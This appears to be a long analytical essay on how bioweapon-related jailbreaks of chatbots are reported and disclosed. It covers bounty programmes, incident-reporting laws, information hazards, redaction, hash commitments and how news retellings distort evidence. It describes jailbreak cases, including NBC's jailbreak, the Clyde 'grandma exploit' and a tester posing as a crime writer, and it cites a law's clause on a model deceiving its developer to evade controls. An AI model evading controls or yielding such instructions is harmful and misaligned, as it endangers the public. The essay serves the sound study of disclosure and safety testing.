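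Reports of biological jailbreaks go to separate, private programmes. According to OpenAI (2025), the one for GPT-5 accepted applications from 25 August to 15 September 2025. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten biological and chemical questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five biological questions. In July 2026 the company made this a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. According to OpenAI (2026), only GPT-5.6 remained in scope from the end of that month.

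The chance of winning a prize falls quickly as the number of questions rises. If a jailbreak works on each question 80% of the time, independently, the probability that it works on all of them in one run is 0.8^5 ≈ 33% for five questions and 0.8^10 ≈ 11% for ten. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot never answers a dangerous question. A claimed prize is much stronger evidence of a flaw than one alarming transcript, if the company's graders judged the answers properly.

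The public may never hear about either result, because accepted testers sign a non-disclosure agreement. The terms for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". NBC doesn't specify which call for submissions it answered, but it published its findings, so it was probably not reporting as an accepted tester in the GPT-5 biology programme.

### Secrecy and its costs

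There are good reasons to keep part of this material secret. Attackers can use a working jailbreak until the company blocks it, and perhaps afterwards on a competitor's chatbot. The chatbot's answers may contain dangerous details. The test questions lose some of their value if people can practise on them, and an attacker might learn from an outline of the questions which subjects worry the company most.

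These reasons apply much less to the findings and communications than to the prompts and completions. A tester who says "the safeguards on this version failed on three of five questions, and the company took four months to reply" gives an attacker very little. But the statement may embarrass the company, and the agreement appears to cover it. Relman's confidentiality agreement similarly kept him from naming the chatbot he tested.

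Longpre and colleagues mainly object that other developers don't get warned. They found little evidence that AI companies publish reports or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. If testers can't tell the other companies either, an attacker who discovers the flaw independently may be able to exploit it at every company except the one that paid for the report. Invitation-only programmes also exclude people with relevant skills whom the company hasn't thought to approve.

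The tester could address most of these concerns on both sides by keeping the prompts and answers secret indefinitely, telling other affected developers at once, and publishing a short summary after an agreed time. The summary would cover the model, the test dates, the number of attempts and whether the company had fixed the flaw.

### Legal protection for testers

A company can offer researchers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against those who follow its rules. In a 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI denies this protection to anyone who uses extortion, threats or "other tactics to elicit a response under duress", and requires disclosure to be unconditional. Demanding money for silence clearly breaks these rules, but it is less clear whether announcing a firm publication date does, which is normal in coordinated disclosure.

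SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI's 2026 Safety Bug Bounty follows the rules of the company's security bounty, with several additions. Its testers therefore probably have similar safe harbour protection. But the Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks, so safe harbour may not cover someone who tries to obtain weapons instructions without joining the private biology programme. That person may also lose their account, even if nobody sues.

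One company's promise doesn't bind another, so a tester who tries the same jailbreak on three companies' chatbots needs permission from each. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors. The US Copyright Office allows some research on protected systems, as Longpre and colleagues mention, but this copyright exemption wouldn't excuse breaking laws on weapons or national security. Anonymous reporting offers practical protection, but makes it harder for the developer to ask questions or agree on a publication date.

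### When developers have to tell a government

A dangerous answer that leads to no harm doesn't normally trigger a mandatory report under the main AI laws in California, New York or the EU.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires actual harm, such as injuries after the theft of a model or a catastrophe to which a model contributed. The exception is a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A chatbot that only answers a user's question about poison doesn't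 meet that exception.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious damage to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights. Because indirect harm counts, a poisoning could qualify even though a person administered the poison. Developers usually don't have to report a dangerous answer that nobody acted on.

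The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would go further. It would give developers of designated models seven days to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce, and less if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Its sponsor, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, says in his office's announcement, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong".

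Under this bill, a developer would have to report some capabilities even if they had caused no harm. These are capabilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological or other weapons, if those people couldn't otherwise do so and the risk to the public was serious. This is a test of uplift, so a frightening transcript would not be enough. If the instructions didn't work, or a textbook helped just as much, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The bill's exemption for some behaviour seen only in evaluations covers models that evade human control, not help with weapons, so a company's own red-teaming results could trigger a report.

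The bill also covers near misses, in which serious harm was reasonably likely but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it. The bill gives a user's lack of capability or intent as one example of what might prevent harm. The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. If a user received correct instructions for a pathogen but had no laboratory skills, the safeguards failed, yet the company could argue that harm was never likely. The Commerce Department's rules or the courts would have to settle how likely the harm must have been.

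The seven days would start when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred. A well-documented report from an outside tester could presumably start that period. If the developer ignored the report, the Secretary could impose a penalty of up to $2 million for a violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately.

The public would see little of this, because the bill exempts developers' reports from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. It also largely bars their use as evidence against the company that submitted them. These protections might make companies more candid, but they would also prevent a reporter from using the government's copy to check a transcript. Commerce would have to inform congressional leaders and committee chairs within 30 days, or within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing. The bill offers no legal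 protection to outside testers.

Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) as H.R. 9477 on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's page for the bill lists its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and no further action. A Senate bill to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents followed on 21 July, according to AIP's page on the *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*. Neither bill imposes duties on developers unless it becomes law.

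## What to publish, what to withhold and who may check the rest

A tester who has told the developer about a dangerous answer still has to decide how much of it to make public. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) reserves the term "information hazard" for risks from the spread of true information. So if a chatbot's instructions are nonsense, a newspaper can print most of them and let chemists point out the mistakes. It has to withhold correct instructions, which leaves readers least able to check the reports that matter most.

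An editor who doesn't know whether an answer is correct has to treat it as correct. Heavy redaction therefore reflects caution and isn't evidence that the instructions would have worked.

Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of information hazard. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea is an idea hazard if a skilled person could work out the details from it. Pointing to an especially effective option is an attention hazard, even if the option is already public, because it saves an attacker from searching through many worse ones. Google replied that Gemini's list of cattle pathogens was public information, but that doesn't rule out an attention hazard. Blacking out quantities and sequences removes only the data hazard.

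Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a newspaper prints four pathogens from a chatbot's list and blacks out the fifth, attackers learn which one the experts fear most, so removing all five names reveals less.

### What each omission costs the reader

Reporters and researchers have made quite different choices about what to leave out.

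| Omission | Example | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The pathogen in Relman's test | A sense of how much harm the answer could do, and any way to compare it with the literature |
| The prompt | NBC News' jailbreak | The ability to repeat the test or see how much the tester's wording contributed |
| The product | The chatbot Relman tested | The company's reply, independent tests and any way to avoid the product |
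| The dangerous passages | Alexe's screenshots | Any way to judge the accuracy for themselves |
| The whole conversation | Tristan Harris's claim about Llama 2 and anthrax | Nearly everything except the claimant's reputation |

Alexe published screenshots of her conversation with DeepAI and blacked out the sensitive parts. She named the platform and disclosed that she had posed as a crime writer, but she didn't name the virus. Readers can try a similar question on the same site, but they can't repeat hers. They also depend on her to judge whether the answers were accurate, because she ran the test, redacted the screenshots and compared the answers with the literature herself.

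Readers usually lose little when a report leaves out the specific agent, since a broad category such as "a virus that infects livestock" gives them most of what they need. They lose more when it leaves out the dangerous passages, but an editor has no choice, and a description of each cut can replace part of what is lost. For Marlow, the fictional chatbot, the description might read as follows and would teach an attacker almost nothing: "The chatbot wrote four steps here, in about 200 words. Two chemists read them separately and both found the same error."

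### Naming a product before its maker has fixed it

NBC News named the OpenAI models that its jailbreak worked on, although the company appeared not to have fixed several of them. Naming them avoided the problems that secrecy caused in Relman's case. The scientists who gave transcripts to The New York Times worried that publicity could guide attackers, but they also hoped it would push companies to make their products safer.

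Hiding the chatbots' names would not have slowed a patient attacker much either. If one of five leading chatbots has the flaw, someone who tries them in random order will find it on the third try on average. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told the Times that the models' safeguards are "like a flimsy wooden fence". If she is right, attackers hardly need a newspaper's help to get past them.

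But some attackers aren't patient. A person who is angry one evening may give up after the first refusal, and a headline that names an obscure website could send them straight to a chatbot that answers. Naming the product also narrows the search for a working prompt. Researchers and frequent users have publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks, according to NBC, and trying them all on one product takes much less time than trying them on ten.

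The arguments for naming a well-known chatbot are stronger, provided the company has had some weeks to respond and the prompt stays secret. A longer delay makes sense for a little-known service that answers dangerous questions when asked plainly, because an attacker then needs little more than the name. Waiting for a fix is mostly pointless with an open-weight model, since downloaded copies will keep the flaw.

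### Reviewers, custodians and levels of access

The simplest way to have withheld text checked is to show it to outside specialists and publish their names. NBC named its reviewer, Stef Batalis, and the Times named some of the specialists who commented on its transcripts. Readers can look up a named reviewer's field, employer and earlier opinions. They also need to know whether the reviewer saw the whole transcript, who chose that transcript, and whether the reviewer was free to disagree in public.

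Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each of seven reviewers has a 1% chance of leaking the text, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^7, or about 7%. A newspaper can lower the risk by having reviewers read the text on a screen in its office instead of emailing them a copy.

Reviewers' verdicts are hard to revisit if the tester deletes the transcript, so it helps to deposit the original with a custodian. A government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, would have the expertise to judge what it stored. But it may hesitate to contradict companies whose cooperation it needs, and a journalist may not want to give the state a document that could identify a source. A university or a non-profit avoids some of these problems, but may have weaker security and less certain funding.

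The custodian also has to decide who may read the text. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, address a similar problem with software that could help someone engineer a pathogen. They sort these tools into four levels of risk and would release only the least risky ones to everybody. Users of the others would have to show that they are legitimate, with lighter requirements for using a tool through an API than for downloading it. The developer can monitor an API and cut off access, but can't retrieve a file it has released.

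A custodian could apply the same distinction to transcripts by letting many qualified people read one under supervision but letting very few take a copy. Carter and Butchello also want access requirements to be fair to legitimate users in unusual circumstances. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, requires an institutional email address, and a similar rule for transcripts would exclude many freelance reporters and independent researchers, including some of the people most likely to question a company's account.

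### How *Science* handled AI-designed toxins

The best worked example of graded access concerns DNA orders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to look for sequences from known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could rewrite the sequence of ricin so that this software missed it. Thousands of rewritten versions passed the checks of two large DNA companies. The team later extended the test to 72 proteins, helped the makers improve the software, and published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). The improved software still missed a small fraction of more than 75,000 variants, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

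The study used only computers, so it didn't establish that the rewritten toxins would work. But publishing the sequences could have helped someone get past the software. Bruce Wittmann, one of the researchers, recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two. Deciding what to put in the paper took from a year and a half to nearly two years.

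Some experts advised the team to disclose everything so that others could build defences, while others advised keeping the details secret. Peer reviewers for *Science* asked for some of the details the team had withheld. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes an informal rule the team used early on to decide whom to tell. If somebody already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours, keeping the secret from them achieved little.

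Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, said on the podcast that she and her colleagues tried to judge what difference each piece of information would make to someone who could already find everything else. As a result, the 2025 paper contains much that the December 2024 preprint left out. Some biologists who had signed commitments on responsible design told her they found the paper more convincing than earlier warnings because it included data. Their reaction suggests that withholding too much can make a true warning less persuasive.

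The team divided the remaining material into three groups: the rewritten sequences, the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught, and the computer code. Alexanian works for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, which handles requests for this material. The podcast and Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describe the procedure:

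1. A researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts considers the request.
3. If the committee approves it, the researcher signs an agreement with non-disclosure terms and receives the material.
4. If the committee refuses, the researcher gets a list of reasons and can dispute them.

Alexanian said most people at a recognised institution, or with a good explanation for not having one, should get access. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules also allow the material to be released once the danger has passed, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

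Release may eventually be reasonable. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that the AI tools may not be good enough to produce working proteins that also get past the improved software. For now, they still withhold the detailed data of their own follow-up study from publication and offer those data through IBBIS too.

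They do publish the overall scores, but number the software providers instead of naming them. On one of the harder tests, the four providers' tools scored from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The numbering may stop attackers from choosing the DNA company with the weakest software, but it also stops DNA companies from using the paper to choose the best software.

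Microsoft, whose researchers led the *Science* study, pays for the access scheme, and IBBIS, which runs it, employs one of the authors. A sceptic therefore has to ask a co-author's employer for the evidence. There is no sign that IBBIS has treated critics unfairly, but this weakness matters more for a disputed transcript. A transcript's custodian should have no connection with the tester or the chatbot's maker. The non-disclosure terms should also let a reviewer publish a verdict, including the number and seriousness of any errors, without quoting the instructions.

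Some checks might not require anyone to read the text. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes SecureDNA, a screening system that began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019. SecureDNA compares customers' orders with a database of dangerous sequences while both are encrypted, so the customers' designs stay private and nobody can search the database for dangerous sequences to use. A similar system could perhaps detect whether a transcript contains a sequence from a secret list, but not whether the instructions around that sequence make sense.

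### Committing to a transcript without showing it

A tester who has to keep a transcript secret for months can use a hash commitment to prove later that they didn't alter it. This method uses the same kind of short digital fingerprint that can protect signed chat records from tampering.

1. The tester saves the full record in one file, including the date, the model, the settings and all failed attempts.
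2. A program generates a long random string and adds it to the file.
3. A standard function called SHA-256 turns the result into a code of 64 characters. The same input always gives the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to find another input that gives it too.
4. The tester publishes the code somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper article, and keeps the file and the random string secret.
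5. Months later, a reviewer receives the file and the string in private, runs the same function and compares the result with the published code.

If the codes match, the text existed when the tester published the code and hasn't changed since. The reviewer needs an exact copy of the file, because even an extra space at the end of a line would produce a different code.

The random string prevents guessing. If a tester published a code for only the name of a pathogen, an attacker could run a list of 200 pathogens through the function in less than a second and see which one matched. If the tester added a random 128-bit string, the attacker would also have to guess the string, which has 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible values. At a trillion guesses a second, finding it would take about 5 × 10^18 years on average.

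A tester could also use a commitment for the product's name. They would publish a code for the name on the day of the test and reveal the name once the company had fixed the flaw. Readers could then be sure that the tester hadn't switched to a different company.

A tester who uses a separate code and random string for each message can reveal part of a conversation. If a conversation with Marlow has twelve messages, the tester can publish four harmless ones and their strings. Anyone can then check that those four are unchanged without seeing the other eight.

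A matching code doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the transcript. Someone could write a fake transcript and publish its code, and the two would still match a year later. Evidence of who wrote the text has to come from somewhere else, such as the company's log or a notarised connection. A dishonest tester could also publish codes for ten transcripts and later reveal only the most convenient one. Reviewers should ask how many codes the tester has published, and treat a refusal to reveal the transcript behind any of them as a reason for doubt.

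### What the law says about holding and publishing such text

US law generally protects the publication of true information, but information about nuclear weapons is a partial exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, along with some data on nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. Because the definition doesn't depend on who wrote the text, officials could argue that a correct answer about weapon design is Restricted Data even if a chatbot assembled it from public sources.

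Under the Act, it is a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or give another country an advantage, or with reason to believe the data will do either. The government can also ask a court to stop publication, as it did in 1979, when a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional. A tester with a detailed nuclear transcript should talk to a lawyer before showing it to anyone, including a reviewer.

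For other weapons, the main US rule on instructions is section 842(p) of Title 18 of the US Code, which depends on what the person sharing them intends or knows. It covers explosives and weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological ones. The section makes it a crime to distribute information about making or using these weapons with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or to give it to a particular person knowing that they intend to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. A newspaper that prints a redacted transcript to expose a safety failure has neither the intent nor the knowledge that the law requires.

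In the UK, having the text can be a crime. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information of a kind likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. The courts have read the offence as covering information that would give a terrorist practical help, so it probably covers a working set of instructions but not a vague overview.

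A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence, and the Act mentions journalism and academic research. Once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, prosecutors have to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Other excuses can count, so a company's red-teamer has a plausible case, but someone who collects dangerous answers as a hobby is taking a serious risk. Publication can be a separate offence under section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 if the publisher intends to help terrorists or is reckless about whether the text will help them.

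These rules also affect how a tester arranges a review. A specialist in London who accepts a transcript by email also possesses it, and needs their own excuse for having it. Before anyone sends the transcript, the tester or newspaper should write down the purpose of the review, who will read the transcript, where they will keep it and when they will delete it.

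## How a report changes as others repeat it

Newspapers withhold the dangerous parts of a transcript, so other outlets usually have only the first article to work from. These outlets shorten and reword it, and some of their changes alter what the evidence appears to show.

### Retellings of the Times investigation

A short retelling can be accurate. Ynetnews was more careful than other outlets. Its article *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* says that David Relman was testing a chatbot before its release and that the account of the conversation is his own.

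The New York Times wrote that some experts had shared "more than a dozen chatbot conversations" with its reporters. StrategyPage's *NBC Weapons* (2026) changed this to transcripts from more than a dozen experts. Three people could supply a dozen conversations, so the change may greatly inflate the number of witnesses. The mistake may come from another sentence in the Times article, which says that dozens of experts thought AI had increased the risk of a biological attack. The Times doesn't say that all of those experts had transcripts.

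Much of the StrategyPage article reads as if someone had replaced the words of an earlier text with synonyms. The "infamous" pathogen becomes "disreputable", and Relman, who has advised the federal government, is said to have "directed" it. He told the Times that he found the chatbot's "deviousness and cunning" chilling, but the article quotes him as finding its "deceitfulness and expertise" distressing. It attributes Dario Amodei's statement that biology worries him most to unnamed "investigators". It also omits the Midwestern scientist's remark that his 8,000-word virus protocol was not entirely accurate. A reader can catch some of these changes by searching for the exact words of a quotation, since a real one usually appears in the original too.

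Futurism reported that a chatbot gave Relman "viable instructions", but the Times does not say that anyone found them viable. Futurism also wrote that Relman withheld the company's name for fear of inspiring an attack. His reason was a confidentiality agreement, so Futurism's version makes a contract with the company look like a safety precaution. OpenAI had said that the weather-balloon chat did not meaningfully increase anyone's ability to cause harm. Futurism applied this statement to expert stress testing in general, which makes OpenAI seem to dismiss the work of its own testers.

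Other retellings changed who could get the answers. Da Costa writes in *Leading AI Models Just Taught Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that chatbots give instructions for biological warfare "to anyone who asks". In the original, most of the people asking were specialists, and the chatbots refused some requests at first. Da Costa also says that DNA companies "miss 75%" of AI-designed bioweapons. The Times gives no such figure, and the *Science* study it describes didn't test whether the sequences would work as weapons.

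Smaller changes can mislead as well. The Times said only that an AI company had hired Relman, but Newser's *On This AI Front, 'Very Large Potential for Destruction'* (2026) calls it "a major AI company", which narrows down which company it could be without any evidence. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) softens the story by describing the attack plan as part of a "hypothetical release scenario". The word "hypothetical" is defensible because nobody carried out the plan, but a reader might conclude that the chatbot had been discussing a thought experiment.

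### Retellings of the Journal investigation

People who can't read the Wall Street Journal's article can still compare its retellings with each other. The claim about accuracy became more certain in some of them. The last version below comes from an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's entry on the story is titled *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures*.

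| Version | Claim about accuracy |
|---|---|
| The Journal, as quoted by Pearl | Experts judged some answers "deadly accurate", said people familiar with the matter |
| Herald Business | Experts found some answers lethally accurate |
| CybersecAsia | ChatGPT gave "detailed, workable answers" |
| OECD | The answers "have been verified as accurate" |

Herald Business left out the people familiar with the matter, so readers can't tell that the experts' verdict is second-hand. CybersecAsia dropped the word "some" and implied that the instructions would work. The OECD's summary uses the word "verified", which suggests a formal check that none of the fuller accounts describes. The summary and Herald Business both use the phrase "refusal rules", so the summary may be based on that article or a closely related one.

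The claim about other companies' chatbots also varies. Herald Business calls Claude and Gemini "similarly vulnerable", but other accounts mention only that these chatbots were asked similar questions, without reporting their answers.

The retellings also disagree about when the conversations took place, so a reader of two of them could mistake one investigation for two. Relative dates are especially easy to misread later. The Decoder wrote "since last summer" in July 2026, and someone reading the article in 2027 may think it means the summer of 2026.

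### The napalm story and the missing product

In April 2023, a story spread that a chatbot had explained how to make napalm while playing somebody's grandmother. Herald Business retold it in July 2026 as an example of how users persuaded ChatGPT to break its rules. In this version, ChatGPT refused at first and then gave in. The article used the story to illustrate OpenAI's discovery that the chatbot could forget its guidelines during long conversations.

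Kotaku's *People Are Using A ‘Grandma Exploit’ To Break AI* is much closer to the source. The exchange was an example someone shared on the social network Mastodon, and the chatbot was Clyde, from the messaging service Discord. Clyde used OpenAI's technology, but Discord's product could have had different instructions and filters from ChatGPT's. Kotaku's own subheading names ChatGPT, so the confusion between the two products started early.

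Kotaku describes no refusal in the grandmother exchange, and Clyde complied at the start of the conversation, so the story is a poor illustration of a chatbot that forgets its rules over time. In another example in the same article, involving a cartoon script, Clyde refused at first. Somebody may have merged the two examples, or the Journal may have described a separate case at OpenAI that happened to resemble the one on Discord.

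There is little evidence that others repeated the result. Kotaku describes other users who got Clyde to write about napalm in a different fictional setting. Gizmodo Australia, which republished Kotaku's article, includes a post by a user who implied that he got a related request to work on ChatGPT after first failing. He had asked for malicious software, so his post doesn't show that ChatGPT gave anyone a napalm recipe. Neither article gives the number of attempts or reports that a chemist checked Clyde's answer.

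Retellings of the NBC News tests also blurred which products had failed. *ChatGPT safeguards can be hacked to access bioweapons instructions* (Awesome Capital, 2025), an article reposted on a blog, calls all four models that failed "ChatGPT iterations" and counts them among OpenAI's "most advanced". But two of the four are open-weight models that run outside ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's main model, GPT-5, resisted the jailbreak.

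### How people edit the AI Incident Database

Most entries in incident databases summarise news stories, though the databases look more authoritative than news sites. At the AI Incident Database, human editors write a short account of each event, called an "incident", and attach each article about it as a "report". A second article about the same event should add a report, not a new incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident.

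Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors choosing the main source for a new incident to avoid articles that rewrite earlier coverage without adding reporting. They want "reportedly" or "allegedly" in a title when a claim comes from a news story or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits an event or a court makes a finding, editors can state it directly. "Reportedly" indicates where a claim came from and doesn't mean that editors have checked it or doubt it.

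The database's entry for the NBC tests, *Incident 1238*, has one report attached. The database appears to have no entry for the Times or Journal investigations. The NBC entry's title describes "OpenAI ChatGPT Models" as "Reportedly Jailbroken", which again makes the open-weight models sound like part of ChatGPT. The incident date is 10 October 2025, the day the blog reposted its article, so it is probably when NBC published, not when the reporters ran the tests. The entry also lists the general public among the parties harmed, although nobody was hurt. A program classified the cause as "AI" and the intent as "Unintentional", even though journalists had deliberately used a jailbreak.

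Under the guide's current standards, the tests would probably not count as an incident. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing, as well as security demonstrations that lead to no harm or near harm. Editors can record such cases as "issues" instead. But this version of the guide dates from 1 October 2026, almost a year after the NBC entry's incident date, and it doesn't require editors to reclassify every old entry. A count of incidents across several years may therefore include entries classified under different rules.

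### How software runs the OECD monitor

The OECD's monitor relies much more on AI. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024:

1. A news service called Event Registry groups articles that seem to cover the same event and tags those about AI.
2. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, sort the events into incidents (which led to harm), hazards (which plausibly could) and unrelated events.
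3. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three articles by different outlets, chosen by the outlets' rank in their countries.
5. Software compares the summary with existing ones, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together.

In the third step, retellings can outweigh the original article. Suppose the first article carefully describes a test in which nobody was hurt, and the model labels it a hazard. If two rewrites make the danger sound more immediate and the model labels both "incident", the event becomes an incident by two votes to one. The OECD currently generates the summary when it adds an event, so the summary may not include a newspaper's later correction. The OECD warns that it doesn't verify the articles.

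OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons*, the monitor's entry on the Times investigation, shows how loosely the models can apply the definitions. It calls the case an incident partly because the chatbots' use has "led or could lead to significant harm", but "could lead" describes a hazard. It also cites the doctor arrested in Gujarat as possible evidence of "realized harm", although police stopped him before any attack. The entry combines two separate events, the expert tests and the doctor's alleged plot.

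The OECD's entry for the napalm story, *Discord's AI Chatbot Clyde Tricked into Sharing Dangerous Instructions via 'Grandma Exploit'* (2023), names the right product. The OECD counts the story as an incident because it treats the spread of dangerous knowledge as a harm. By that reasoning, almost any successful jailbreak test that reached the news would be an incident. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude such tests, so totals from the two collections aren't comparable.

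One event can also become several entries. The OECD adds articles to an event for four days, and warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit or an anniversary could therefore produce a second entry for an old case.

The monitor can count the same event twice within days. On 11 May 2026, it listed OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026), about the shooting at Florida State University. Two days later, it listed OECD's *ChatGPT Implicated in Multiple Fatal Incidents* (2026), which combines a shooting by a Florida student, almost certainly the same one, with a fatal overdose in California and two poisonings in South Korea. The first entry attributes the claim about ChatGPT's role in the shooting to the victims' families, while the second states as fact that the student used ChatGPT to plan it.

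### Counting original observations

To judge how much evidence there is, readers should count original observations, not articles. An original observation comes from somebody who saw the exchange, ran the test or examined the log. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that a newspaper would be three times as likely to publish it if it were true. One article raises the probability that it is true to 75%. Five independent investigations of the same quality would raise it to

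3^5 / (3^5 + 1) ≈ 99.6%

Five rewrites of one investigation leave it at about 75%, however many different outlets publish them.

One article can also contain several observations. The Times investigation draws its evidence about chatbots' answers from at least four sources: the reporters' own tests, Kevin Esvelt's transcripts, the Midwestern scientist's protocol and Relman's account. The Journal may have had many sources, but they all described conversations from the same company's logs, so their accounts are less independent than they seem.

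Serious analysis can rest on a single observation too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes an earlier exercise in which chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, and notes that "a slew of reports" followed the news of it. Those reports may contain useful policy arguments, but discussing the exercise is not a second test of the chatbots.

A later article adds an observation if its reporter reads the transcript, repeats the test or finds another witness. A company's confirmation that the exchange took place also counts if the reporter got it directly from the company instead of quoting an earlier statement. Suppose twelve articles report that Marlow, the fictional chatbot, explained how to make a banned poison. Nine cite the same newspaper, and two cite a database entry that summarises the newspaper's story. The twelfth article's reporter asked Marlow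 the question twenty times and counted how often it complied. The reader has two investigations to weigh, the newspaper's and the twelfth article's, and only the second gives a compliance rate.
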